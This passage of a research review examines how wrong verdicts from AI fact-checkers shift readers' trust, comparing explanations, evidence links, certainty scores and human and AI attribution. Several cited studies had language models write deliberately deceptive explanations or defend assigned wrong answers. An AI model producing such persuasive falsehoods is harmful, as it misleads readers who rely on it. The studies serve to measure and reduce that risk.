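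We can use these results to estimate the effect on trust in the earlier base-rate example. Suppose the tool from that example, which calls 10% of true posts false and catches 95% of false ones, displays only its "false" verdicts, as warning labels. If 500 of 1,000 posts are true, its 475 correct warnings lower an average reader's trust in false posts by a total of 475 × 0.78 = 370 points. Its 50 wrong warnings lower trust in true posts by a total of 50 × 0.96 = 48 points. If 900 posts are true, the totals are 74 points for false posts and 86 for true ones, so the labels do more harm than good.

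The balance would improve if the tool also displayed its "true" verdicts. At 0.93 points each, the 810 correct ones would add about 750 points of trust. That estimate is surely too high for an ordinary feed, where readers already trust most true posts, but even a tenth of that gain would outweigh the net loss from the warnings.

### Why unsure verdicts can push either way

Unsure verdicts had different effects in the two experiments. ChatGPT's unsure verdicts raised belief in false headlines, while "unverifiable" verdicts from the GPT-5.1 chatbots lowered trust in false headlines. For true headlines, "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in the first study and slightly raised it in the second.

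The wording may explain much of this. GPT-3.5 often described how a story could be true and then advised readers to check it with credible sources. The newer chatbots visibly search the web, then put the word "unverifiable" at the top of their answer. A reader could reasonably infer from a failed news search that the event probably did not happen. That inference is sensible for a presidential speech supposedly given last week, but much weaker for a local event an hour ago that no journalist has covered yet.

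An operator should therefore test the wording of its unsure verdicts on both true and false claims, especially comparing "we found no reports of this" with "it is possible that this happened".

### ChatGPT's credibility labels

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports what looks like a much stronger effect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people to four conditions, one of which showed ChatGPT's assessment of each of 21 political headlines as "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". People's ratings of accuracy, from 0 to 10, followed these labels closely. We calculate from the published statistics that the labels accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings.

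The study used ChatGPT's own assessments as labels instead of assigning labels regardless of whether the headlines were true. It also does not report which headlines were true or how many labels were correct. We therefore cannot use it to determine the effect of a wrong label.

It also overstates what labels do in general. People would probably believe a headline that ChatGPT calls accurate anyway, so ratings would match the labels to some extent even if nobody saw the labels. Comparing each headline's ratings with and without its label would remove this problem. Hoq and colleagues say that in further models, ratings rose with favourable labels and fell with unfavourable ones, but they do not print those models.

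Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, analysed what appears to be the same data. Seeing ChatGPT's labels accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings between the labelled and control groups. The labels may still have had an effect, because increases for some headlines can cancel out decreases for others, and the change did vary a good deal from headline to headline. They counted 63 combinations of headline, party and label, which equals 21 headlines times three political groups and implies that each headline always carried the same label.

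### Assigning the errors at random

In all these AI experiments, each claim came with the verdict the model gave it, so the effect of a wrong verdict is hard to separate from anything unusual about the claims that models get wrong.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that controls the errors more closely, crossing correct and incorrect AI verdicts with high and low certainty and with different kinds of explanation. But it uses only eight claims, chosen so that the AI was right about some and wrong about others. That leaves about two claims for each combination of true or false claim and correct or incorrect verdict, and each claim still has a fixed verdict.

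Research on other warning labels makes it plausible that the errors themselves cause the harm. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on warning labels even when the labels were on the wrong headlines. An unjustified warning can also make people discard accurate information, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. Horne and Nevo argue that people have learned to rely on labels because the ones they normally see come from humans and are mostly right. If so, people might rely on labels less after seeing many wrong ones, but correct labels would then have less effect too.

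A better experiment would have a current model write a "true", a "false" and an "unsure" answer for every claim. Researchers would randomly assign which answer each participant saw, with some participants seeing none. Every claim would appear in every condition, so differences between claims could not be mistaken for effects of the verdict. The experiment would need at least dozens of claims, and the researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

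It should also measure belief more finely than yes or no. Someone whose confidence in a true headline falls from 95% to 55% still answers "yes", so the 12.75-point fall may miss a wider loss of confidence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants rated their belief on a slider from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI's answer. A slider could also show an operator whether a wrong verdict changes a few readers' minds completely or leaves many slightly less sure.

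## Checking what a persuasive explanation adds to the error

A wrong verdict can do more harm when it comes with an explanation. Readers who see only the label "false" have to decide how far to trust the checker, but an explanation also gives them specific claims to believe, such as a date, a quotation or a denial from somebody's office. When the verdict is wrong, some of those details are false or irrelevant, and readers are poorly placed to notice because people mostly ask about things they don't know.

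Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how well people cope with wrong explanations. They recruited 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five conditions, and gave each person 20 claims to judge, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia by a search program. A third saw the claims with a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from the same ten passages. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

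People judged claims correctly 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation took about one minute per claim to read and the passages took two and a half, so the explanation looks like the better product.

The result looks much worse when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right. When its explanation was correct, people's accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for people who judged the same claims unaided. When it was wrong, accuracy was 35%, compared with 49% unaided. People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

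People who did reject a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which makes them more accurate but may also leave readers with fewer clues when the models are wrong.

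### The break-even point

A correct explanation raised accuracy by 26 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14. If the tool is right about a share *a* of claims, the average change in accuracy is

26*a* − 14(1 − *a*),

which is positive when *a* is above 14/40, or 35%. At ChatGPT's 78%, the formula gives a gain of 17 points, close to the 15 that Si and colleagues observed.

The threshold is suspiciously low. A tool that gets 35% of true-or-false claims right is worse than a coin toss, and reversing every verdict would make it more accurate. It breaks even here because participants followed 87% of the right verdicts but only 65% of the wrong ones. We don't know whether they would respond the same way to a tool that was usually wrong.

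The estimated 14-point loss is also imprecise because it rests on about 70 judgments by 16 people. The spread of their scores gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 30 points to a gain of about 2. If the true loss is 30 points, the break-even point rises to 54%.

Even if the threshold were known precisely, exceeding it would be a poor reason to deploy a tool, because the threshold averages over people who gain and people who lose. Suppose a tool correctly judges 90% of claims about national politics but only 30% of claims about one region's local news, and that 90% of questions are about national politics and the rest are about that region. The tool is right 84% of the time overall, far above the threshold, but people who ask about that region end up 2 points less accurate on average than they would be without it.

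The formula also gives every error the same weight. Someone persuaded that a genuine drug recall is a hoax could lose far more than someone gains by learning that a celebrity quotation is fake. At 78% accuracy, the tool does net harm if the harm of misleading one person is more than about 6.6 times the benefit of setting one person right. An operator who answers health questions could easily believe the harm is that large.

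The formula also leaves out what happens after the first reader judges the claim. That person may repeat the mistake to others and may keep believing it after a correction. Wrong verdicts that spread further or are believed for longer than correct ones would need extra weight.

An explanation has to be right more than 35% of the time to beat no help at all, but an operator could show people the evidence passages instead. Compared with the passages, the explanation raised people's accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong, so it has to be right about 70% of the time to match them.

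### Both sides, or the evidence

Si and colleagues tried two ways of reducing over-reliance. One group saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Another group saw the ordinary explanation together with the ten passages. The last column of the table combines the other two columns for a tool that is right 78% of the time, so its figures can differ by a point or two from the overall accuracy the researchers measured.

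| What people saw | Accuracy when the ordinary explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 58% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 76% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 69% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 74% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77% |

Arguments for both sides removed the harm done by wrong explanations, but also more than half of the benefit of right ones. Compared with an ordinary explanation, they make readers more accurate on average only if the tool is right less than 60% of the time.

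They did so much harm because ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. In the paragraph against the claim, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth, but in the paragraph for it, ChatGPT just asserted that he was third. A reader with no other information had to guess which to believe. In about a quarter of the written comments, people said that both paragraphs reached the same answer, which was a useful clue that ChatGPT could not find a case for the other side.

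Adding passages to the explanation raised accuracy on the wrong verdicts from 35% to 43%, below the 54% with passages alone. With 16 people per group, neither difference is clear. The combination has the highest figure in the last column but took the most time, at 2.7 minutes per claim.

A larger and more recent study found the same contrast between explanations and evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

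People's overall accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation, and these differences could be due to chance. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers with an explanation, compared with 71.5% with the article and 64.7% with the paragraphs. These averages imply that they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with an explanation, 26% with the article and 19% with the paragraphs. With an explanation, they also accepted nearly all the right answers, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

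By the same arithmetic, the explanation would have to be correct about 74% of the time to match the paragraphs and 82% to match the whole article. These thresholds are not far from the 70% in the earlier experiment, although the task was different. They apply only if people read the evidence, which paid participants are more likely to do than someone scrolling through a feed.

### The same verdict with and without reasons

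Si and colleagues had no group that saw a verdict without reasons, so their results can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts with and without reasons in a study of 589 people. Participants rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's feedback on each, and could then change their rating. About half saw only "This is true" or "This is false". The rest saw the same verdict followed by "because" and a reason written by GPT-3.

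About half the feedback was wrong. Every headline had both a correct and an incorrect version of the feedback, so the wrong verdicts were not limited to unusual claims.

Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and wrong explanations raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the published estimates are a fall of 1.72 points from the label and another 0.72 from the explanation. The statistical model appears to compare wrong feedback with correct feedback, so some of these differences may come from correct verdicts moving belief the other way. If the estimates for true headlines are also relative to those for false ones, the actual falls were about 1.0 and 0.4 points. Either way, adding an explanation increased the label's effect by 40–45%.

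Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and suggest that deceptive explanations have more effect because they are more novel. The difference may also arise because someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much after an honest explanation, but can raise it a lot after a deceptive one.

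### Who resisted, and what they noticed

Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were not reliably less affected by wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Danry and colleagues used three questions from the cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Three questions are a crude measure, so this is weak evidence that reflection makes no difference.

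After reading a deceptive explanation, people who said they knew more about the topic believed false headlines slightly more than other participants did. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when their logic had a gap. The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. For example, one deceptive explanation supported a made-up story that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, roughly cancelling what an explanation added to the label's effect. On true headlines the difference was similar but not statistically significant.

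Logical reasoning does little to protect readers against an invented fact, however. To discredit the true headline that Joe Biden had visited US troops in Poland, GPT-3 wrote that Biden had never visited troops there, only in Germany. That claim, if true, would make the headline false, so a reader can reject the explanation only by knowing or looking up where Biden had been.

These explanations were more polished than a random sample of GPT-3's output. The researchers generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, ranked them by relevance and lack of repetition, and kept one of each kind for 28 headlines. They wanted to test the effect of deceptive explanations at their best, so the results apply better to deliberate manipulation than to a fact-checking service's typical mistakes.

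GPT-3's explanations were also deliberately deceptive, since it had to finish the sentence "This is FALSE because" about true headlines. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake may hedge or contradict itself, as one did about Hughes. But it may also have been misled by a real source, such as an outdated article, which it can then cite. Honest errors could therefore be less persuasive than these explanations or more so.

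The effect may not extend to every topic. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covers all 1,192 participants, about half of whom rated trivia statements instead of headlines. Wrong labels strongly affected belief in trivia, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect. Perhaps people with no stake in a trivia question accept the answer without needing a reason.

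One of the trivia items may have been mislabeled. The paper's example of a true statement is that the black box in a plane is black, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so if the experiment used this item as printed, participants who believed the "deceptive" AI were right.

### False trust

In a more recent study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every right judgment. Each condition had 25 participants.

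| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust", and conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their figures support only part of this. An argument for the answer made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right answers by more. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to their being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. These people were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

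On these averages, arguments for and against were the only format that led people to accept more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than the answer alone. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Si and colleagues also found a fall for wrong verdicts. The increase for right answers does not conflict with their results, because they compared this format with an ordinary explanation, which also did better than it on right answers here.

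Operators who judge explanations by user ratings risk rewarding misleading ones. In the study, participants rated one-sided arguments helpful more often than any other format. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time.

### Reasons that readers can check

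Explanations sometimes make errors easier to catch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People who saw the AI's prediction and its explanation agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the prediction.

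Readers can check each step of the explanation against the text of an LSAT question because the question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a news claim usually depends on facts outside the claim. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes scoring AI justifications by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving this score requires outside information suited to the subject. For a fact-check, that would often mean a source the reader can open.

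In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people chose which of two AI answers they found more trustworthy, then chose again after seeing added explanations. Naming sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation when the question was factual or technical, but people's choices did not always match the quality of the answers. If readers trust an answer for its links without opening them, links make a wrong verdict more dangerous.

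Citations worked better when they linked directly to the relevant evidence. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset, and its citations opened the analysis behind each claim in a small window. People rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate.

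*Show me the evidence* is the closest test on fact-checking, and its results are more reassuring than those of Danry and colleagues. The 208 participants could open two evidence documents beside each AI verdict and had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used 39.5% of wrong verdicts with an explanation defending the verdict and 35.5% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly everyone opened at least some of the evidence.

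The explanations did reduce how much people read. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55–57% of those who saw one. The extra reading may have protected people in this experiment, where the documents were one click away and the instructions described them as reasonably reliable. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. An operator that relies on links to catch errors should measure how often its users click them.

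### Certainty and conversation

A wrong verdict may also do more harm when it is stated with high certainty. In the same fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of verdicts when the AI's stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. High certainty was no more common among right verdicts than wrong ones, so favoring high-certainty verdicts gave people no real help in avoiding errors. A certainty score is useful only if the tool is right more often when the score is high, which an operator can check in its audit.

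Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help. People who read why the AI was unsure used 32.1% of wrong verdicts, compared with 35.5% among those who saw only a percentage, but the difference was not significant. Some found the explanations contradictory and confusing. In other research that the paper reviews, simple hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" have reduced over-reliance. But DeVerna's results for unsure verdicts showed that the rest of the answer can still make a false story sound plausible.

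Follow-up questions give a chatbot more chances to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an assistant. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. Arguing in conversation was much more persuasive than simply stating that "the correct answer is A". The model was little more persuasive when it defended a correct answer than when it defended a wrong one.

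People who saw the correct answer after each conversation did learn to distrust a bad assistant. They followed a consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the wrong assistant 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Users of a fact-checking chatbot usually don't get such feedback. If it wrongly tells them that a photograph is real, they may never find out, and so have no reason to trust its next answer less.

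## Comparing the damage with a human fact-checker's mistake

Human fact-checkers make mistakes too, so an operator choosing between an AI service and a human one needs to know whether the same mistake does more damage when people think it came from an AI or from a human. To find out, researchers could write a wrong verdict for each of several dozen claims, then tell a random half of the participants that the verdicts came from an AI and the other half that they came from a professional fact-checker. Because the wording would be identical, any difference in belief would be due to the stated source. Repeating the test with correct verdicts would show whether the source matters for all verdicts or only for wrong ones.

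If each participant judged one claim, the experiment would need about 1,570 people per name to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share who believed the claim.

No published experiment appears to have compared the damage from a wrong AI fact check with the damage from a wrong human one. DeVerna and colleagues compared AI fact checks with human ones, but all their human checks were correct. The answer has to be inferred from experiments that each lack part of the design needed for a direct comparison.

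### Wrong labels under different names

Lim (2024) came closest to making this comparison in *Fact Checking Chatbot*. In the experiment, 527 residents of Singapore rated 16 headlines, mostly about Covid-19, in screenshots of a WhatsApp-style chatbot that labelled each headline "true" or "false". Half of the labels were wrong. The chatbot attributed its labels to a government website, the newspaper *The Straits Times*, or an "Artificial Intelligence fact checking system", or gave no source.

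Scores ran from 1 for a confident wrong answer to 4 for a confident right one. When the label was wrong, people averaged 2.33 if it was credited to AI and, by our calculation from the published averages, about 2.48 if it was credited to the government, a newspaper or nobody. When the label was right, they averaged 3.02 with AI and about 2.89 with the others. Crediting the label to AI therefore seems to have made people a little more accurate when it was right and a little less accurate when it was wrong. On wrong labels, people scored significantly lower with AI than with the government or the newspaper, but Lim reports no significant difference between AI and no named source.

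These differences may come from the headlines rather than the source names. Four sources, two kinds of headline and two kinds of label make 16 combinations, and there were 16 headlines, so each combination had one headline. Lim does not describe rotating the headlines between sources. If the headlines that carried the AI's wrong labels happened to be harder to judge, the result would look the same.

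Another result suggests that the particular headlines affected the scores. When the chatbot named no source, people scored much higher on false headlines (2.88) than on true ones (2.46), a wider gap than with any named source. A few unusually easy or difficult headlines would explain this more plausibly than the missing name.

The institutions in this experiment are also poor substitutes for an independent fact-checker. Many headlines were about the Singapore government, so its website was checking claims about itself. Participants said they trusted the government most and AI least, but they followed 68% of the AI's labels and only 58% of the government's. Lim suggests that people saw AI as more objective on these topics. Whatever the reason, a survey about trust is not a reliable way for an operator to predict whose mistakes people will follow.

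In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants judged health headlines after seeing what earlier participants thought and the opinion of a supposed human expert, marked with a graduation cap. Some also saw an AI's prediction. In the first two experiments the AI was always right, so the expert must have been wrong whenever the two disagreed, and the AI helped most in those cases. In the third, the AI was right only 80% or 55% of the time, and its wrong predictions misled people.

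An exploratory analysis found that the AI had more influence than the expert. But the AI's measured influence includes its indirect effect through earlier participants, whose opinions later ones could see. The expert's opinion also appeared among those of ordinary participants, where it was easier to overlook than a fact-checking organisation's verdict under a post would be.

People may also respond similarly to misleading text whether they think a human or an AI wrote it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced participants whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. The researchers warn that this may depend on the topic, since earlier work suggests people rely on AI more for technical questions than for emotional or moral ones.

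### An unjustified warning with no AI involved

A mistaken warning can do damage even when AI isn't mentioned. In April 2017, researchers showed 434 US adults a four-minute C-SPAN recording of three members of Congress speaking about health care, a UN resolution on Israeli settlements, and New York's subway. After some unrelated questions, participants read a made-up news article about the speeches. One version was accurate, one got 11 of 20 facts wrong, and one was too vague to include the facts. About half the participants then saw a warning that some of the article was inaccurate. Everyone then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the video.

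The warning was unjustified for people who had read the accurate article, and misleading about the nine facts that the partly false article got right. The experiment therefore gave three tests of the tainted truth effect. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals that we calculated from the published standard errors.

| Accurate facts tested | Change in correct answers after the warning (points) |
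|---|---|
| Nine facts in the accurate article | −8.4 (−15.2 to −1.6) |
| The other 11 facts in the accurate article | −4.9 (−11.0 to +1.2) |
| Nine facts in the partly false article | −4.4 (−11.3 to +2.6) |

Only the first of these is statistically significant, though all three are in the same direction. Across all 20 facts in the accurate article, the average loss was about 6.5 points. Without a warning, people who read that article scored about 16 points higher than people who read the vague one, so the warning undid roughly two-fifths of what readers had learned from the accurate article.

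It also made people less sure of what they had seen. After the accurate article, the share of "none of the answers are correct" answers rose from about 7% to 15%. The article also lost credibility, whether or not it contained errors. *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* (Lubag, 2024) describes later research in which warnings and fact-checks also reduced the credibility of accurate news.

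The 8.4-point loss and the 12.75-point fall in belief that followed ChatGPT's wrong "false" verdicts come from experiments that measured different things, so the larger fall doesn't show that the AI's mistakes were worse. People in the 2017 experiment had just watched the speeches, so they could weigh the warning against their own memory. Someone who asks a fact-checker about a headline usually has no such memory and might accept a wrong verdict more easily. The 2017 warning was also vague about which facts were wrong and did not come from a named fact-checker. A specific verdict from a named fact-checker could well have had a larger effect on belief in the fact it addressed and a smaller effect on belief in the rest of the article.

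### Correct fact-checks under different names

There is much more evidence on how a checker's name affects responses to correct verdicts. That evidence is also relevant to mistakes if readers can't easily distinguish wrong verdicts from right ones. The experiment with GPT-5.1 chatbots suggests that they often can't, since wrong "false" verdicts lowered trust about as much as correct ones. If so, a name that makes correct verdicts more persuasive should do the same for wrong ones.

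Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people in total. Participants read fact-checks identified as either human work or AI-assisted, meaning that an AI had written the whole check or had automatically retrieved a human one. The fact-checks still improved discernment when people knew AI was involved, even among those who had not viewed AI positively beforehand. In some cases, knowing about the AI made Republicans see less political bias in the check.

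AI warnings have sometimes done better than human ones. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users a mix of true and false posts. Depending on the condition, warnings on the false posts came from an AI tool, fact-checkers, the platform or other users. All four reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI's warnings reduced it slightly more than the rest. The AI's advantage was clear among people who distrusted news organisations but absent among those who trusted them. Participants on average distrusted news organisations, so the overall advantage might disappear in a more trusting population.

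*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025), published by the London School of Economics, reports a similar difference. Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans fictional posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. AI labels reduced reactions, reposts and comments on false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect.

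The effects were small, though. Labels of all kinds, taken together, reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Engagement is also an imprecise measure of belief, because people may accept a label and still comment to criticise the post, or scroll past without believing the label.

Conservatives did not prefer an AI checker in every experiment. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did in two experiments with 370 people in the US and UK, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the news source's reputation. Horne found no reliable difference by political leaning. These experiments used different posts, measured different outcomes and took place between about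 2020 and 2025, while public opinion about AI was changing quickly.

The name of the product may matter more than the fact that it is an AI. *@Grok Is This True?* includes a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by Grok or Perplexity. The checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. A partisan user base therefore doesn't necessarily make responses partisan, and an operator would have to test whether its own product's name does.

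Asking people directly whom they trust can hide differences like these. Liao and colleagues compared AI and human fact-checkers in an experiment with 291 US adults. Participants thought AI was objective and accurate but lacked human judgment, and these two opinions cancelled out, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. They considered AI better at noticing suspicious wording and humans better at combining evidence from several sources. The experiment did not test mistakes, but these views might make people more likely to believe an AI's mistake about signs of fakery and a human's mistake about evidence.

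Older results were less favourable to machines. In *Trust It or Not*, participants trusted a fact-checker's warning more than warnings from machine-learning software. In the first of its two experiments, only the fact-checker's warning helped people tell fake news from real news, but this advantage did not reappear in the second.

### Labels on content and labels on checkers

Other studies seem to contradict this, finding that people trust content less when it is labeled as AI-made. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, reported two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling them false lowered ratings by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and even when a person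 had written it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found a similar effect in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a study of a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. A note saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale but had no detectable effect on support for the policy. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images also reduced belief in the posts' claims, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

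These labels describe how content was made, which readers may take as a clue to whether it is true. For a photograph, it is often a very good clue. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also distinguishes between a label that explains where content came from and a warning that it may be inaccurate. When a fact-check is labeled as written by AI, the label describes the fact-checker and leaves open who made the claim.

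Readers who distrust AI will therefore believe a true headline less if it is labeled "AI-generated", but they will believe it more than other readers do if an AI has wrongly called it false, because they will give the verdict less weight. If their distrust removes a tenth of the verdict's effect, a mistake that would have lowered belief by 12.75 points would lower it by about 11.5. The AI's correct verdicts would also lose a tenth of their benefit.

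The distinction is less clear when the verdict comes with an explanation, because the explanation is also content. The medical review describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which messages debunking misinformation seemed less persuasive when labeled "AI-written", whether an AI or a person had written them. Such a label would tend to make an AI's explanations less persuasive whether they were right or wrong.

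Readers may also judge bad arguments less harshly when they think a human wrote them. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate how logical comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Comments containing a logical fallacy averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The human label seems to have made people less critical, since fallacious comments scored about the same with the AI label as with none. If readers treat fact-checks the same way, a badly reasoned explanation would do more damage when a human signs it. But the study used ordinary comments rather than fact-checks, and the researchers had introduced participants to logical fallacies beforehand.

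How much people distrust text labelled as AI-made also depends on what they think the AI did. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that AI had only improved the style of the text or written a first draft, and the label did not make these participants sceptical. A fact-checking service that labels its work "AI-assisted" may therefore get a different response from one that uses "AI-generated", even if both work in the same way.

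### What equal mistakes probably do

This evidence suggests that, on average, the same wrong verdict probably does about as much damage to one reader's beliefs whether it is attributed to an AI or a human. Chae and Tewksbury found that knowing about the AI did not stop fact-checks from working, and the differences in the other experiments are mostly small and point in both directions. Even in Lim's experiment, where the AI's wrong labels looked worst, they did only about 0.15 points more damage than the other wrong labels, compared with the average 0.48 points of damage from getting a wrong label instead of a right one.

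This is an inference from correct verdicts and one flawed test of wrong ones, so a difference of a few points either way would not be surprising. The difference could also be larger in some groups than it is on average. In Horne's experiment, people who distrust news organisations were more responsive to AI warnings, so they may be misled more by an AI's mistakes than by a fact-checker's. For Grok, the damage probably depends on the reader's political party.

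A chatbot that people have often caught making mistakes might lose its influence faster than a human fact-checker with the same record. Wang and colleagues note that people tend to distrust algorithms more after being reminded of an algorithm's earlier errors. But this distrust would protect only the users who find out about the chatbot's mistakes.

### Who answers for the mistake

An AI fact-checker and a human one can persuade each reader equally and still do different amounts of damage. The total damage also depends on how often each is wrong, how many people read its mistakes, how long the mistakes stay up, and whether anyone has a duty to correct them.

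Many professional fact-checkers have signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, which commits them to publish and follow a corrections policy. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) argues that publishing incorrect fact-checks could seriously damage an organisation's reputation, and describes this as a major hurdle to fully automated verification. It suggests using AI internally instead, to present evidence and a proposed conclusion to a human fact-checker, who then checks the claim and writes the article.

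None of this makes a human's mistake less convincing, and a reader may even believe it more readily because the organisation is known to be careful. But the policy does provide a way to correct the mistake. A published fact-check has a named organisation behind it and a page where anyone can find the verdict, dispute it and later see the correction. A private chat has no such page, and the operator may never learn that the answer was wrong.

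An operator could adopt the same rules by publishing a corrections policy, keeping a record of verdicts and giving users somewhere to report errors. But it would have far more mistakes to handle. An organisation that publishes five fact-checks a day and gets 2% of them wrong makes a mistake about once every ten days, and an editor can look into each one. At the same error rate, a service that answers 8,100 requests a day, as Grok did in early 2026, would make 162 mistakes a day.

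## Tracing how a wrong verdict spreads

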